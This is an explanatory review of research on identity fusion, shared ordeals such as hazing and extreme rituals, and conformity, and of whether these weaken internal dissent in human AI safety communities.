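# Ritual bonding, identity fusion and internal dissent in AI safety communities

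## What is identity fusion, and why might it weaken dissent?

Ritual bonding is the growth of attachment to a group through shared ceremonies, ordeals or sacrifices. Armies, religious orders, fraternities and protest movements all practise some form of it. An ordeal here means a painful, frightening or exhausting experience that members share or that the group demands of them. Psychologists call such experiences dysphoric, and some people come out of them with an unusually strong tie to the group. Since 2009 psychologists have called the strongest form of this tie identity fusion. A fused person feels at one with the group and takes its fate personally, while their personal self stays active.

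The worry about ritual bonding, for any group that needs to get hard questions right, is a chain of four links:

1. An ordeal creates a bond among the people who go through it.
2. The bond lowers dissent, meaning open disagreement with a group's belief or norm, voiced inside the group in order to change it.
3. Less dissent means worse error correction, so the group finds and abandons fewer of its false beliefs.
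4. False core claims therefore survive, a core claim being a belief that gives the group its reason to exist.

Good evidence for one link is weak evidence for the whole chain, because each link can fail separately. Some ordeals leave people isolated or traumatised. Bonded members may complain more than lukewarm ones because they care how things turn out. A group with few internal critics may still catch its mistakes if experiments, rivals or events expose them. A group that is bad at correcting errors may still have a core claim that happens to be true. Modest effects also shrink quickly over several links. In a simple linear model where each step acts only through the next, the total effect is the product of the effects along the way, so four links of 0.3 standard deviations each would leave an effect of about 0.008 standard deviations.

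AI safety communities are overlapping networks of researchers, forum writers, funders and activists who try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Members work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small charities, and many argue with one another in public on websites such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Their core claim, roughly, is that very capable AI systems could do catastrophic and perhaps irreversible damage, and that work today can make this less likely. Members disagree a good deal about the odds and about what to do. Nobody can test the core claim by letting the catastrophe happen, so they have to rely partly on argument where other fields could run quick experiments.

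Dissent is easy to confuse with disengagement and with reporting wrongdoing. Suppose a researcher decides that her institute is wrong about how AI systems become dangerous. She dissents if she argues the point at the weekly meeting, and disengages if she stops attending instead of trying to change anything. If she tells a regulator that the institute misreported its test results, she is reporting wrongdoing, which concerns somebody's conduct and which she could do while agreeing with every belief the institute holds. A bond might plausibly affect the three differently, for example by reducing quitting and increasing argument, so evidence about one can't simply stand in for evidence about the others.

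### The theory

In *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024) trace the idea of fusion to conversations in 2005 between the psychologists William Swann in Texas and Ángel Gómez in Madrid about the 2001 attacks on the Twin Towers and the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The leading account of group loyalty at the time was the social identity perspective, which psychologists had built to explain prejudice and discrimination. Its central notion is group identification, which means seeing oneself as a member of a group and valuing the membership. In the classic version, identification works by depersonalisation. As the group comes to the front of someone's mind, they see themselves less as an individual and more as a typical, interchangeable member.

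In *Identity Fusion*, the founding paper, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009) described a fused person as someone who keeps a strong individual self and puts it at the group's service. They thought this explained extreme behaviour better than depersonalisation does. A depersonalised member might be good at conforming but would lack the initiative for extraordinary acts, which by definition the typical member does not perform.

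Three years later, *When group membership gets personal* (Swann, Jetten and colleagues, 2012) developed this into a full theory. *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion* (Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2015) set out the theory's four principles and contrasted them with the social identity perspective.

The agentic personal self principle holds that a fused person's individual drive keeps motivating them even when they are thinking mainly about the group. In one series of studies, researchers had high school students sprint, ride an exercise bike or play dodgeball, on the theory that physical arousal activates the individual self. Exercise made strongly fused students more generous towards a needy group member.

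Identity synergy means that the personal and group selves reinforce each other, so disturbing either one prompts people to act for the group. The 2009 paper tested this with Spanish students, who first listed five of their own faults. Four or five months later, 602 of them learned that a stranger had read their self-description. Half heard that the stranger had spotted four of the five faults. The other half heard that the stranger had spotted only one and otherwise thought better of them than they did of themselves. According to the theory, people like to be seen as they see themselves, so even flattery can unsettle them. Fused students who had received the flattering feedback then said they were more willing to fight and die for Spain than fused students whose self-image the stranger had confirmed. The feedback made no difference among students who were not fused.

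Relational ties are bonds to particular people. An identified member values the group as a category, whereas a fused member also sees the others as irreplaceable individuals, something like kin. The 2012 paper distinguishes local fusion, which occurs in small groups such as families and work teams, from extended fusion, in which people project the same family feeling onto a nation or religion, most of whose members they'll never meet. An AI safety community could involve both, since a research group of eight people can belong to a network of thousands.

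The last principle, irrevocability, is the claim that fused people stay fused, and it has held up worst. The data mainly show that fused people keep their rank relative to others. Fredman and colleagues describe four samples, over 1,000 people in all, in which the most fused third kept their rank better than the rest for up to 18 months. Average levels of fusion can still change. Spaniards' fusion with Spain fell after a royal corruption scandal and two separatist efforts, though their willingness to fight and die for the country did not, and Swann, Klein and Gómez now concede that "irrevocable" was too strong. Persistent fusion matters for dissent because it keeps potential critics in the group. When members of their own group ostracised them, strongly fused people responded by declaring more commitment to it.

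### How psychologists measure fusion

The original measure is a single question with five pictures. Each shows a small circle for the self and a large circle for the group, with an overlap of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Respondents pick the picture that best represents their relationship with the group, and only those who choose the last one, with the self wholly inside the group, count as fused. In the 2009 paper, 81 of 200 Spanish students (40.5%) chose it for Spain, and the rate in an American sample was about half that. Choosing this picture is therefore common, and most people who do so obviously don't want to die for their group.

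Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues (2011), in *On the Nature of Identity Fusion*, replaced the picture with written statements. They began with 13, then dropped two that respondents found confusing and four that didn't fit well with the rest. The remaining seven include "I am one with my country", "My country is me", "I make my country strong" and "I am strong because of my country". The last two are meant to capture reciprocal strength, the sense that self and group strengthen each other. Researchers can replace the country with any other group.

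Respondents rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the score is the average of the seven ratings. Most people score below 3, the middle of the scale. The average was 2.03 among 1,981 Spanish students and 2.12 among 357 Americans, while the same two samples averaged 3.08 and 3.65 on a standard identification questionnaire. People more readily say that their country's successes are theirs than that they *are* their country.

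The verbal scale gives more stable scores than the pictures. Over six months, its test-retest correlation was .71, compared with .56 for the pictures and .44 for the identification questionnaire. Picture answers had clustered around two peaks, which suggested that people either are fused or aren't, but verbal scores followed a bell curve. Gómez and colleagues acknowledged that the two peaks might have come from the way respondents read the pictures. Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse (2025), in *Fusing concept to theory*, report that researchers now commonly treat fusion as a matter of degree. They also describe a digital version in which people move the two circles themselves. The "fused" participants in a study may therefore be those who picked one extreme picture or those in the upper part of a continuous range, and the two groups may not behave alike.

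### Fusion with leaders, values and causes

Almost all early studies asked about fusion with a country. The 2012 theory already allowed for fusion with God or a calling, and the 2024 revision formally states that the target can be a group, a leader, a value, an ideology or a cause. *Feeling Understood fosters identity fusion* (Gomez, 2024) measured fusion with a group, a value and a leader in parallel studies. Among Spaniards asked about the war in Ukraine, fusion with the country, with President Zelenskyy and with freedom each independently predicted willingness to fight.

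A person's fusion with a group can be stronger or weaker than their fusion with its leader or its values. Most Trump supporters in one study were more loyal to Trump than to the Republican party, while Clinton supporters in another reported more fusion with the Democratic party than with Clinton. Imprisoned jihadists reported stronger fusion with their religion than with Muslims as a group, and more willingness to make sacrifices for the religion. When researchers asked members of ISIS and of groups fighting it to choose between their most cherished group and value, those who chose the value expressed the strongest will to sacrifice.

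A person can be fused with a cause but not with the organisation that serves it, which matters a lot for dissent. Swann, Klein and Gómez propose that people fuse with a target partly because it consistently provides whatever drew them to it. On this view, a group that drifts from its values can lose its most devoted members. Some imprisoned jihadists said they had joined for the movement's professed values and left after seeing how its members behaved, and Swann and colleagues interpret the Protestant Reformation in a similar way. In AI safety, someone fused with the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe might likewise become a fierce critic of a company or charity that they think has betrayed that aim.

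But a critic who is fused with the cause would be attacking the organisation in the name of the core claim. Such fusion makes the claim part of the person, and limited evidence from small samples of prisoners suggests that people detach from ideas less easily than from groups. So a community could argue loudly about which organisations have sold out while hardly anyone asks whether the danger is real. Counting the arguments would miss this without also looking at what they are about.

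### Two opposite predictions

Identity fusion might weaken dissent because fused people are thought to experience the group as part of themselves. Swann, Klein and Gómez compare asking why such a person defends the group to asking why anyone protects an arm or a leg. If fused people take criticism of the group as an attack on their own body, their natural response is to ward it off, and they may treat the critic as an enemy. Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse note that the same readiness to suffer for the group can lead fused people to harm fellow members whom they see as a threat to it. If, as synergy implies, unsettling a fused person's view of themselves makes them rally to the group, then a debate that gets personal could strengthen their loyalty even when nobody has criticized the group.

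Strongly fused people may also rely more on intuition when making decisions. In versions of the trolley problem where participants could die to save fellow members, time pressure made strongly fused people more willing to sacrifice themselves and weakly fused people less willing. Strongly fused people's willingness also did not depend on whether their death would save five members or one. Fredman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of intuitive, emotional judgement. If fused members judged criticisms the same way, they would put intuition and emotion ahead of evidence. But extending the finding from self-sacrifice to belief is a stretch, and the trolley studies do not test it.

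The same theory can also predict that fusion strengthens dissent. Fused people keep an active individual self, so they don't wait for the typical member's opinion before forming their own. They also feel more responsible for the group. When Gómez and colleagues asked people whether they felt responsible for their group's actions and able to control them, the answers correlated at .41 with verbal fusion but only .10 with identification. Fused people also seem to take the group's failures personally, which gives them a reason to fix the causes. After the 2008 elections in the United States and Spain, people who identified with the losing party distanced themselves from the defeat, while fused supporters mourned it. Swann, Klein and Gómez suggest that fused people's sense of agency may lead them to resolve their dissatisfactions with the group instead of drifting away from it.

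Fusion theory can predict either more dissent or less, so it needs a condition that determines which to expect. The literature offers a few candidates, of which threat is the best supported. Fusion predicts endorsement of violence mainly when the group faces an imminent danger, and it can predict warmth towards outsiders who seem harmless. By analogy, fused members might tolerate a critic when the group is safe and turn on the same critic when it is threatened. Norms probably matter too, since fused people adopt the group's standards as their own, and fusion with a group that values argument could therefore produce more argument. The effect may also depend on the target of fusion, as the case of the cause and the organisation suggests. All of this is extrapolation from studies of fighting and self-sacrifice. The proper test of the second link is the existing experiments on fusion and criticism,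 including some on willingness to censor opponents and hide a group's wrongdoing.

### Is fusion a distinct thing at all?

The most persistent criticism of fusion is that it is just strong identification under a new name. Proponents reply that fusion is no more strong identification than galloping is fast walking, since a galloping horse uses different muscle fibres and leaves the ground. When Gómez and colleagues gave 889 students the fusion and identification questionnaires together, a model with two separate factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. Swann and Buhrmester (2015), in a short review also called *Identity Fusion*, say that fusion's effects remain after controlling for identification, and that identification predicted the outcomes "weakly if at all".

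That last claim is too strong for the founding paper. In the experiment with the 602 students, identification had a larger coefficient than fusion for both willingness to fight (.26 against .13) and willingness to die (.23 against .14). The analysis put fusion at a disadvantage by reducing it to a yes or no. In the 2011 paper, both fusion measures predicted the same sort of answers six months later better than identification did. The two constructs also overlap noticeably. In the 2009 paper, the pictures correlated at .56 with the most closely related identification questionnaire (about 31% shared variance), and at .26 and .23 with two others. Swann, Klein and Gómez cite these three correlations for the verbal scale, but the 2011 paper reports them for the pictures.

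The item most obviously about taking criticism badly, "When someone criticizes my country, it feels like a personal insult", comes from the identification questionnaire. No item on the fusion scale mentions criticism. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that only fusion, and not identification, threatens dissent.

In *Rethinking Identity Fusion*, a book-length critique, Siromahov and Hata (2023) argue that the theory has several inconsistent definitions of the same concept, and that newer research increasingly fails to distinguish fusion from identification. They seem to be at least partly right. The 2009 paper studied fusion with a country because feelings for a country are largely free of affection for individual members. By 2011, the mark of fusion was seeing the group as a family. The 2024 revision treats family feeling as a contributing factor that fusion doesn't require, and keeps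 only synergy as a defining principle. There were good reasons for each change (people don't have family ties to an abstract value like freedom, for example), but findings from the "family" period may not carry over to people fused with a cause, who are arguably the people who matter most in AI safety.

The other major criticism concerns the outcomes. Most fusion studies measure what people *say* they would do. Swann (2016) gives the obvious reason, which is that experiments on real extreme acts would be unethical. The usual questionnaire has five items on fighting for the group and two on dying for it, and one could suspect that "I'd do anything to protect the group" is merely fusion asked about twice. Gómez and colleagues checked, and the fusion items and the fight-or-die items did separate statistically. It's harder to get around how low the answers are. On a scale from −3 to 3, the fused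 students in the 602-person experiment averaged −1.96 for fighting and −0.67 for dying. They rejected the idea less firmly than everyone else did, which isn't the same as being willing. (In a smaller 2009 study, fused students did come out in favour of fighting, at 0.93.)

A few studies have looked at real behaviour. Among 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011, fusion with the battalion was close to the top of the scale, and some front-line fighters were more fused with their battalion than with their own families. The survey can't show whether fusion led them to fight at the front or resulted from it. A study at a Barcelona hospital measured fusion first and found that transgender patients who were fused with the gender group they were joining were more than twice as likely as others to have had irreversible surgery two years later. Violence remains the field's main concern, however. *When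 the target matters* (Feigin, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) again uses willingness to fight and die as an outcome and adds general support for violence. A score on the fight-or-die questionnaire doesn't show who would tell their closest colleagues in a meeting that they are wrong, which takes a different sort of courage.

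## Do shared ordeals bind people, and for how long?

Psychologists have two main explanations of how an ordeal could attach someone to a group. The older one, effort justification, comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash and will change one of them to get relief. Suppose a student puts up with weeks of humiliation to join a fraternity and then finds its members dull. It is uncomfortable for him to think he went through all that for something that wasn't worth it. He can't undo the humiliation, so he raises his opinion of the fraternity and ends up liking it more than he would have if getting in had been easy.

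In the other explanation, from the anthropologists Harvey Whitehouse and Jonathan Lanman, bonding starts with an experience painful or frightening enough to leave a vivid memory. Bad experiences are harder than good ones to fit into a life story, so the person keeps thinking about what happened and what it meant, and the event gradually becomes part of who they think they are. They know the other members went through the same thing, so they see it as part of who those members are too. The boundary between self and group then blurs, which is called identity fusion.

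The two accounts differ on what makes an ordeal work. Effort justification requires that the person chose the ordeal, because someone who was forced into it has nothing to justify, but it can work on a person who suffers alone. Whitehouse and Lanman's account requires that people suffer together, but not that they chose to, so an earthquake would qualify. Effort justification should also act quickly, while the reflection in their account could take years. Effort justification predicts only a higher opinion of the group, not a feeling of being at one with it.

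### Initiations in the laboratory

In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested effort justification on female students who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some did nothing. All of them then listened to a deliberately boring recording that they believed was a live meeting of the group. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did.

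The reading may have changed something besides how unpleasant it was to join, perhaps by exciting the women or making them curious about what came next. A replication with the same title as the original, *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), tried to rule out several such explanations. It used electric shocks instead of obscene words, and harsher shocks raised people's opinion of the group only when the shocks were a condition of joining.

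These experiments randomly assigned people to suffer or not, which almost no other study in this literature does. But the participants suffered alone, and within the hour they rated a group of strangers they had only heard speak. The results suggest that suffering to join a group can improve a person's first impression of it. They provide little evidence about whether people who suffer together form a lasting tie.

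Later evidence has also cast doubt on dissonance theory. Its most popular test is the induced-compliance procedure, in which participants write an essay arguing against their own view. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Those who feel they chose to write can't attribute the essay to following orders, so dissonance should move their attitude further towards it. A 1983 experiment with ten people per condition found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with some improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Being reminded that they could refuse made no significant difference to participants' attitudes. People who argued against their own view did move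 towards it compared with people who wrote a neutral essay, but they may have been persuaded by the arguments they wrote rather than moved by dissonance.

Participants in those laboratories did not go through an initiation, and Vaidis and colleagues list effort justification as a separate application of dissonance theory, so the 1959 finding still stands, whatever its strength. However, an earlier meta-analysis had found larger effects for induced compliance than for the other dissonance procedures it examined. If experiments using the best-supported procedure can't show that choice matters, the mechanism behind effort justification is less secure than its fame suggests.

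### Hooks, front lines and bombings

In field studies, the ordeals and the groups are real, but researchers can't choose who suffers. For *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues went to the Hindu festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius. Some worshippers only sang and prayed together. Others performed the Kavadi. According to The Independent, they pierced their bodies with needles and skewers, dragged carts from hooks in their skin for four hours and climbed a mountain barefoot. The researchers paid people from both ceremonies 200 rupees to answer questions, then let them donate anonymously to the temple.

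Men who had performed the Kavadi donated more than men who had only prayed, and so did men who had watched it. Those who reported more pain also donated more. Dolan (2013), in *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity*, reports that the researchers controlled for age, religiosity and temple attendance. But the study had only 86 participants, and according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*, only 19 of them went through the ordeal. The men also chose their own ritual, and generous men may be more likely to choose the Kavadi, which involves putting hooks in their backs.

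Effort justification does not easily explain why spectators, who had not undergone the ordeal, also gave generously. Xygalatas suggested that empathy plays a part. At a fire-walking ritual in Spain, he and his colleagues had found that spectators' bodily arousal matched the walkers', but only when the two were socially close. Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* notes that people in the high-ordeal group were more likely to call themselves Mauritian rather than Hindu. If pain had bound them more closely to their own congregation, one would expect the reverse.

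It's also hard for outsiders to judge how much of a sacrifice such a ritual is. In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) asked 369 Tamil and Christian Mauritians to estimate what people lose and gain by taking part in the Kavadi. The Tamils, whose ritual it is, estimated the physical toll as lower and the benefits as higher than the Christians did. A dissonance theorist could say that the Tamils were justifying their sacrifice. The estimates could equally mean that the Tamils never thought the losses outweighed the gains, in which case they had little to justify.

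The survey of Libyan revolutionaries is more dramatic and harder to interpret. *Brothers in arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues, 2014) covered both fighters and non-fighters, including people who repaired vehicles or drove ambulances. The four battalions, all from Misrata, had grown out of bands of three to five fighters who prayed, slept and fought side by side. Asked which one group they felt most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of non-fighters, according to ZME Science. Hardly anyone (1%) was fused with ordinary Libyans who supported the revolution without joining a battalion. As Whitehouse acknowledged, the difference between fighters and non-fighters doesn't settle whether combat produced the bond or men who already felt it were more likely to go to the front.

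### Does reflection do the work?

*Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* (Jong, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies of the step that distinguishes Whitehouse and Lanman's account from its rival. In the first, 93 Republicans and 101 Unionists in Northern Ireland, all over 40, said whether they had gone through any of 12 kinds of bad experience because of their allegiance, such as physical attack or public humiliation. About half had. They also said how much they thought about these experiences and filled in the verbal fusion scale.

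People who had suffered more reflected more, and those who reflected more were more fused. Each extra kind of experience was associated with 0.19 points more reflection, and each point of reflection with 0.29 points more fusion. Through reflection, then, each extra kind of experience predicted about 0.056 points more fusion. Someone who had been through all 12 would score about two-thirds of a point higher than someone who had been through none. But when Jong and colleagues reversed the model, so that fusion led people into trouble and trouble led them to reflect, it fitted about as well. The reversed order is quite plausible for the Troubles, since the most committed people were likely to put themselves in harm's way.

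So the second study looked at an event that nobody had sought out, the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and surveyed 115 current and former residents of the city. The same pattern appeared. This time the reversed model failed when suffering was measured by direct exposure to the bombing, though it still worked a little when suffering was measured by people's own ratings. That supports the theory, although only about a quarter of the sample had any direct exposure.

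The third study was an experiment with 99 people. Half wrote about the bombing and half about running errands in Boston, and then everyone reported their mood and their fusion with the city. Recalling the bombing did not raise fusion overall, only among people in a very negative mood, by about 0.45 points on the verbal scale (p = 0.04). Even this result is uncertain, because participants reported their mood after the writing task, which had strongly affected it. People in a bad mood after writing about a bombing may be quite different from people in a bad mood after writing about errands. The experiment also didn't measure reflection, and it tested the effect of remembering an ordeal, not of going through one.

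### An evolutionary argument

*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues, 2017) offers a mathematical explanation of why people would tend to bond over misery. Its simulations contain 1,000 groups of 4, 8 or 12 individuals. Each group faces a task that benefits everyone if it succeeds, but the effort burdens whoever makes it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Before the task, each group has either good or bad luck, such as keeping or losing a forest full of fruit.

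P is the group's success at the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and h is the importance of its earlier luck. After good luck, the group's chance of survival is proportional to h + (1 − h)P. After bad luck, it is proportional to (1 − h)P, so survival depends entirely on the task. If h is 0.5 and extra effort raises P from 0.4 to 0.5, the lucky group's survival score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, a gain of 7%, while the unlucky group's rises from 0.20 to 0.25, a gain of 25%. The offspring of surviving groups replace groups that die out, so over 20,000 generations natural selection favours individuals who work harder after a shared misfortune. The effect is larger in small groups, and when groups compete with each other rather than struggle against nature.

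The argument is neat, but much of the result comes from the assumptions. Effort in the model is a genetic trait, with one gene that acts after good luck and another that acts after bad luck. The model therefore assumes that individuals can respond differently to the two, and only works out how strong each response becomes. It leaves out culture and fusion, though the paper studies fusion separately through surveys. Misfortune in the model also strikes at random from outside, whereas a fraternity or a religious order inflicts ordeals on its own members, so even a correct model wouldn't establish whether hazing works.

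The same paper reports eight empirical studies with 2,836 participants, and most of the associations are weak. Among 380 American veterans of the Vietnam War, exposure to shared combat experiences correlated at .20 with fusion, which amounts to about 4% of the variation. Among 564 practitioners of Brazilian jiu-jitsu, some of whose clubs make people run a gauntlet of belt-whipping when they are promoted, the intensity of promotions correlated at only .14 with fusion. The jiu-jitsu study has the advantage that more than three in five practitioners had known nothing about their school's promotion rituals before joining. The keenest people therefore probably weren't picking the most painful clubs, although those who hated the whipping could still have left.

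A survey of 146 current and former fraternity and sorority members found a much higher correlation, .43, but it was between fusion and how self-defining people found their initiation, not how harsh it was. An initiation can be self-defining because it was joyful, and people who love their fraternity or sorority presumably remember joining as important. All eight studies relied on self-reports, and Whitehouse and colleagues call for more experiments and longitudinal studies before anyone treats the causal claim as established.

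### The fraternity study

One study followed people through an ordeal as it happened, and its results went against the theory. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), by the anthropologist Aldo Cimino and the psychologist Benjamin Thomas, tracked new members of an American fraternity that hazes. Cimino had permission to survey them, which outsiders almost never get. The study covered six intakes between 2012 and 2014, each with an induction of about ten weeks, and surveyed the recruits at five points. The recruits rated how harsh the induction was and, separately, how much fun it was. According to Kent State University's summary, *Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022), Cimino and Thomas measured solidarity in seven ways so that nobody could say they had picked the wrong one.

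The recruits grew closer to one another and to the fraternity over the weeks. Cimino told Mahapatra (2022), in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, that harshness had small positive links with solidarity, but that these were "dwarfed" by the link between fun and solidarity.

The result is a problem for effort justification, because that mechanism should have shown up within weeks. It counts less against Whitehouse and Lanman's account, since ten weeks may be too short for an ordeal to become part of someone's life story, and the recruits were still going through theirs. Solidarity may also partly explain the fun, because people who already like their fellow recruits will enjoy the parties more. And every intake at the single fraternity studied went through the induction, so the study compares harsher with milder experiences of hazing and can't show what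 would have happened with none.

Cimino says the study isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence on initiations than asking members years later how much theirs meant to them. Cimino and Thomas write in the later *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (2026) that rigorous, direct evidence is minimal for every major theory of hazing, including solidarity. Hazing might have some other effect, such as driving away half-hearted recruits or making newcomers depend on the group's opinion.

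Pleasant experiences can bind people too. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, cite earlier work on folk marches, religious celebrations and the Korrika, a festive relay race across the Basque Country in support of the Basque language. They suggest that it may not matter much whether an event is pleasant or awful, as long as people feel that it is important and that they are going through it together. That would fit the Mauritian spectators as well as the fraternity. A group could then build strong ties without hurting anybody, and having no ordeals wouldn't mean that its ties were weak.

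### How long the bond lasts

Most of the evidence so far comes from one-time surveys or a few weeks of observation. Bautista and colleagues instead surveyed a new sample of Spaniards every November from 2017 to 2022, 22,826 people in all. They used the verbal fusion scale to measure fusion with Spain before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

| Year | Mean fusion with Spain (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
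| 2017 | 2.32 |
| 2018 | 2.26 |
| 2019 | 2.31 |
| 2020 | 2.72 |
| 2021 | 2.43 |
| 2022 | 2.21 |

Fusion rose by about 0.28 standard deviations between 2019 and 2020. Most of the increase disappeared within a year, and fusion was back to normal by 2022. The year of the survey explained less than 1% of the variation between people. Even at the peak, average fusion was below the midpoint of the scale, and Bautista and colleagues concede that they may have measured a weak attachment rather than fusion itself.

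Spain's government, news and daily life also changed in 2020, so the researchers ran an experiment to test whether the hardship itself caused the rise in fusion. They asked 423 students to write about either the toughest months of the pandemic or their last trip to work or school. The first group averaged 2.59 on fusion with Spain and the second 2.37. The paper reports this difference as highly significant (F = 15.14), but its printed means, standard deviations and group sizes give an F of about 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.07. Either one of the figures is a misprint or the result is much weaker than reported. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the experiment adds little to the case that the pandemic caused the rise.

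Their third study surveyed people in Ukraine a month before the full-scale Russian invasion, a month after it began and eight months into the war. It used the digital circle measure, which scores overlap from 0 to 1. Fusion with Ukraine averaged 0.71 before the invasion, 0.89 a month after it began and 0.72 at eight months. Fusion with democracy rose from 0.65 to 0.77, then fell to 0.60. The initial rise in fusion with Ukraine was close to half a standard deviation, larger than any change in the Spanish data.

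The drop is the more surprising finding because the war was still going on. If continued shared suffering kept people fused, Ukrainians should have been at least as fused in the eighth month as in the first. Bautista and colleagues conclude that a terrible experience can trigger fusion but doesn't maintain it.

These findings may not apply directly to a small group. Each wave surveyed different people, so the averages can't show how any individual changed. The pandemic or the war could have left a minority permanently highly fused while everyone else returned to earlier levels, and the averages would have hidden this. None of the samples was representative, and the share of women in the Ukrainian samples rose from 26% before the invasion to 45% at eight months. Above all, the groups studied were nations, and most Spaniards went through lockdown at home with a few other people.

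Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that fusion persists more. It was still high seven weeks after the Korrika, three months after people finished the Camino de Santiago pilgrimage, and nine months into a British study that covered Brexit and lockdown. The Spanish result is also compatible with strongly fused people keeping their rank relative to others, as they did in the older studies.

The pilgrims were still in touch with other pilgrims and still recalling the journey, which may be what keeps a bond going. If contact and retelling matter more than the original pain, a small group that meets every week and swaps stories about its worst year could stay close long after a nation's bond had faded, or it could drift apart just as quickly. The Mauritian and Libyan studies surveyed people only once, and Cimino and Thomas followed their recruits for only ten weeks, so none of this work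 can show which is more likely.

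## Do ordeals and fusion make people conform or silence critics?

Members of a close group could weaken dissent by conforming, which means moving their stated judgement towards the group's, or by silencing people who disagree. Experiments on initiations and moving in sync have looked mainly at conformity, while experiments on identity fusion have looked at cover-ups and censorship.

### Groupthink

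The best-known theory of how closeness harms judgement is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. He thought members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. They consider only a few alternatives, ignore new information about the risks of the one they prefer, seldom consult experts and make no contingency plans. Writers have since blamed groupthink for the Bay of Pigs invasion, Watergate and the Challenger disaster. But Janis relied on case studies, as an article in The Psychologist points out, and apparently found experiments and surveys sterile, so his evidence comes from a handful of famous decisions and can't show how often close groups decide well.

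*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen and colleagues, 1994) combined earlier experiments and found no significant overall effect of cohesiveness on the quality of decisions, although more cohesive groups did decide worse under some conditions. One of those conditions may be a lack of good procedures. *Groupthink* (Callaway and Esser, 1984) found that moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions, and that highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. That pattern appeared only after the researchers had redrawn their categories of cohesiveness, so the evidence is tentative.

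Threat may be another such condition. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) found that giving groups a shared label and threatening their members' self-esteem led them to make poor decisions. This is consistent with the suggestion that fused people tolerate critics until the group is in danger, but a shared label is a very weak form of closeness. In *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) counted 24 variables in Janis's model and found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of them, with mixed results. The popularity of the word "groupthink" is therefore weak evidence that close groups silence their critics.

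### Charades, lipstick and cooked shrimp

*Going to College and Unpacking Hazing* (Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2005) provides the most direct evidence that an ordeal makes people conform. In its second study, 74 male undergraduates came to the laboratory one at a time. Each met two friendly, confident older students, who were secretly working for the experimenters, in a comfortably furnished room. He then performed some short tasks next door, believing that the older students were judging his performance through a one-way mirror.

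The experimenters randomly assigned each man to embarrassing or harmless tasks. Some of the embarrassed men had to act like a dog, act like a slave and mime polishing the boots of someone standing over them. Others danced to a boom box and traced their lips on a mirror in lipstick. The men with harmless tasks did things like pretend to brush their teeth or bounce a ball. After four tasks, the experimenter told every man that he could now join the older students and help judge other people's performances.

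The three watched video clips together, and each gave every performance a score out of ten aloud. On five of the clips, the confederates spoke first and gave nearly identical scores that were unrealistically high or low. To measure conformity, Keating and colleagues took the distance between the participant's score and the average of the two confederates' scores on each of these clips, then added up the five distances. If the confederates averaged 9 and the participant said 7, that clip added 2 to his total. Lower totals mean more conformity.

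The men's total distance from the biased score averaged 7.26 after the embarrassing tasks and 11.10 after the harmless ones, or about 1.5 and 2.2 points per clip. The test statistic implies a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for tasks that took only a few minutes. The confederates didn't know which tasks a man had performed, so they couldn't have put more pressure on the embarrassed ones.

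Study 3 found the same thing with 37 women. Each was blindfolded and then touched, smelled and described one of two sets of objects. One set included a rubbery toy snake, cooked shrimp and dog treats, and the other included a ball, some foil and a scented candle. The women then rated the creativity of other students' descriptions, sometimes aloud and sometimes on paper next to the confederates' marks. Over four biased trials, their ratings differed from the confederates' by an average total of 3.10 after the unpleasant objects and 4.25 after the harmless ones.

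These are good experiments, but it isn't clear that a *bond* caused the conformity. In Study 3 the confederates were warm to half the women and cool to the rest, but this made no difference to how much the women conformed. The men who conformed most didn't find the confederates significantly friendlier, although they did find them more powerful. Perceived power explained only a little of the effect. After Keating and colleagues accounted for it, the standardised effect of the embarrassing tasks fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

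Keating and colleagues prefer an explanation from attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek protection, even from whoever caused it. The women who had handled the unpleasant objects sat closer to the confederates and felt worse when they left. This gives the explanation some support, but sitting closer didn't reliably account for the conformity either.

If ordeals can produce conformity without much affection, a group could quieten its newcomers through initiation even if not all four links in the chain hold. Keating and colleagues cite evidence that this may also happen outside the laboratory. Newcomers to Dutch sororities who found their initiation unpleasant reported frustration, loneliness and less affiliation with the group. Ordeals could therefore reduce dissent even if they bond people only weakly, which makes evidence of weak bonding less reassuring.

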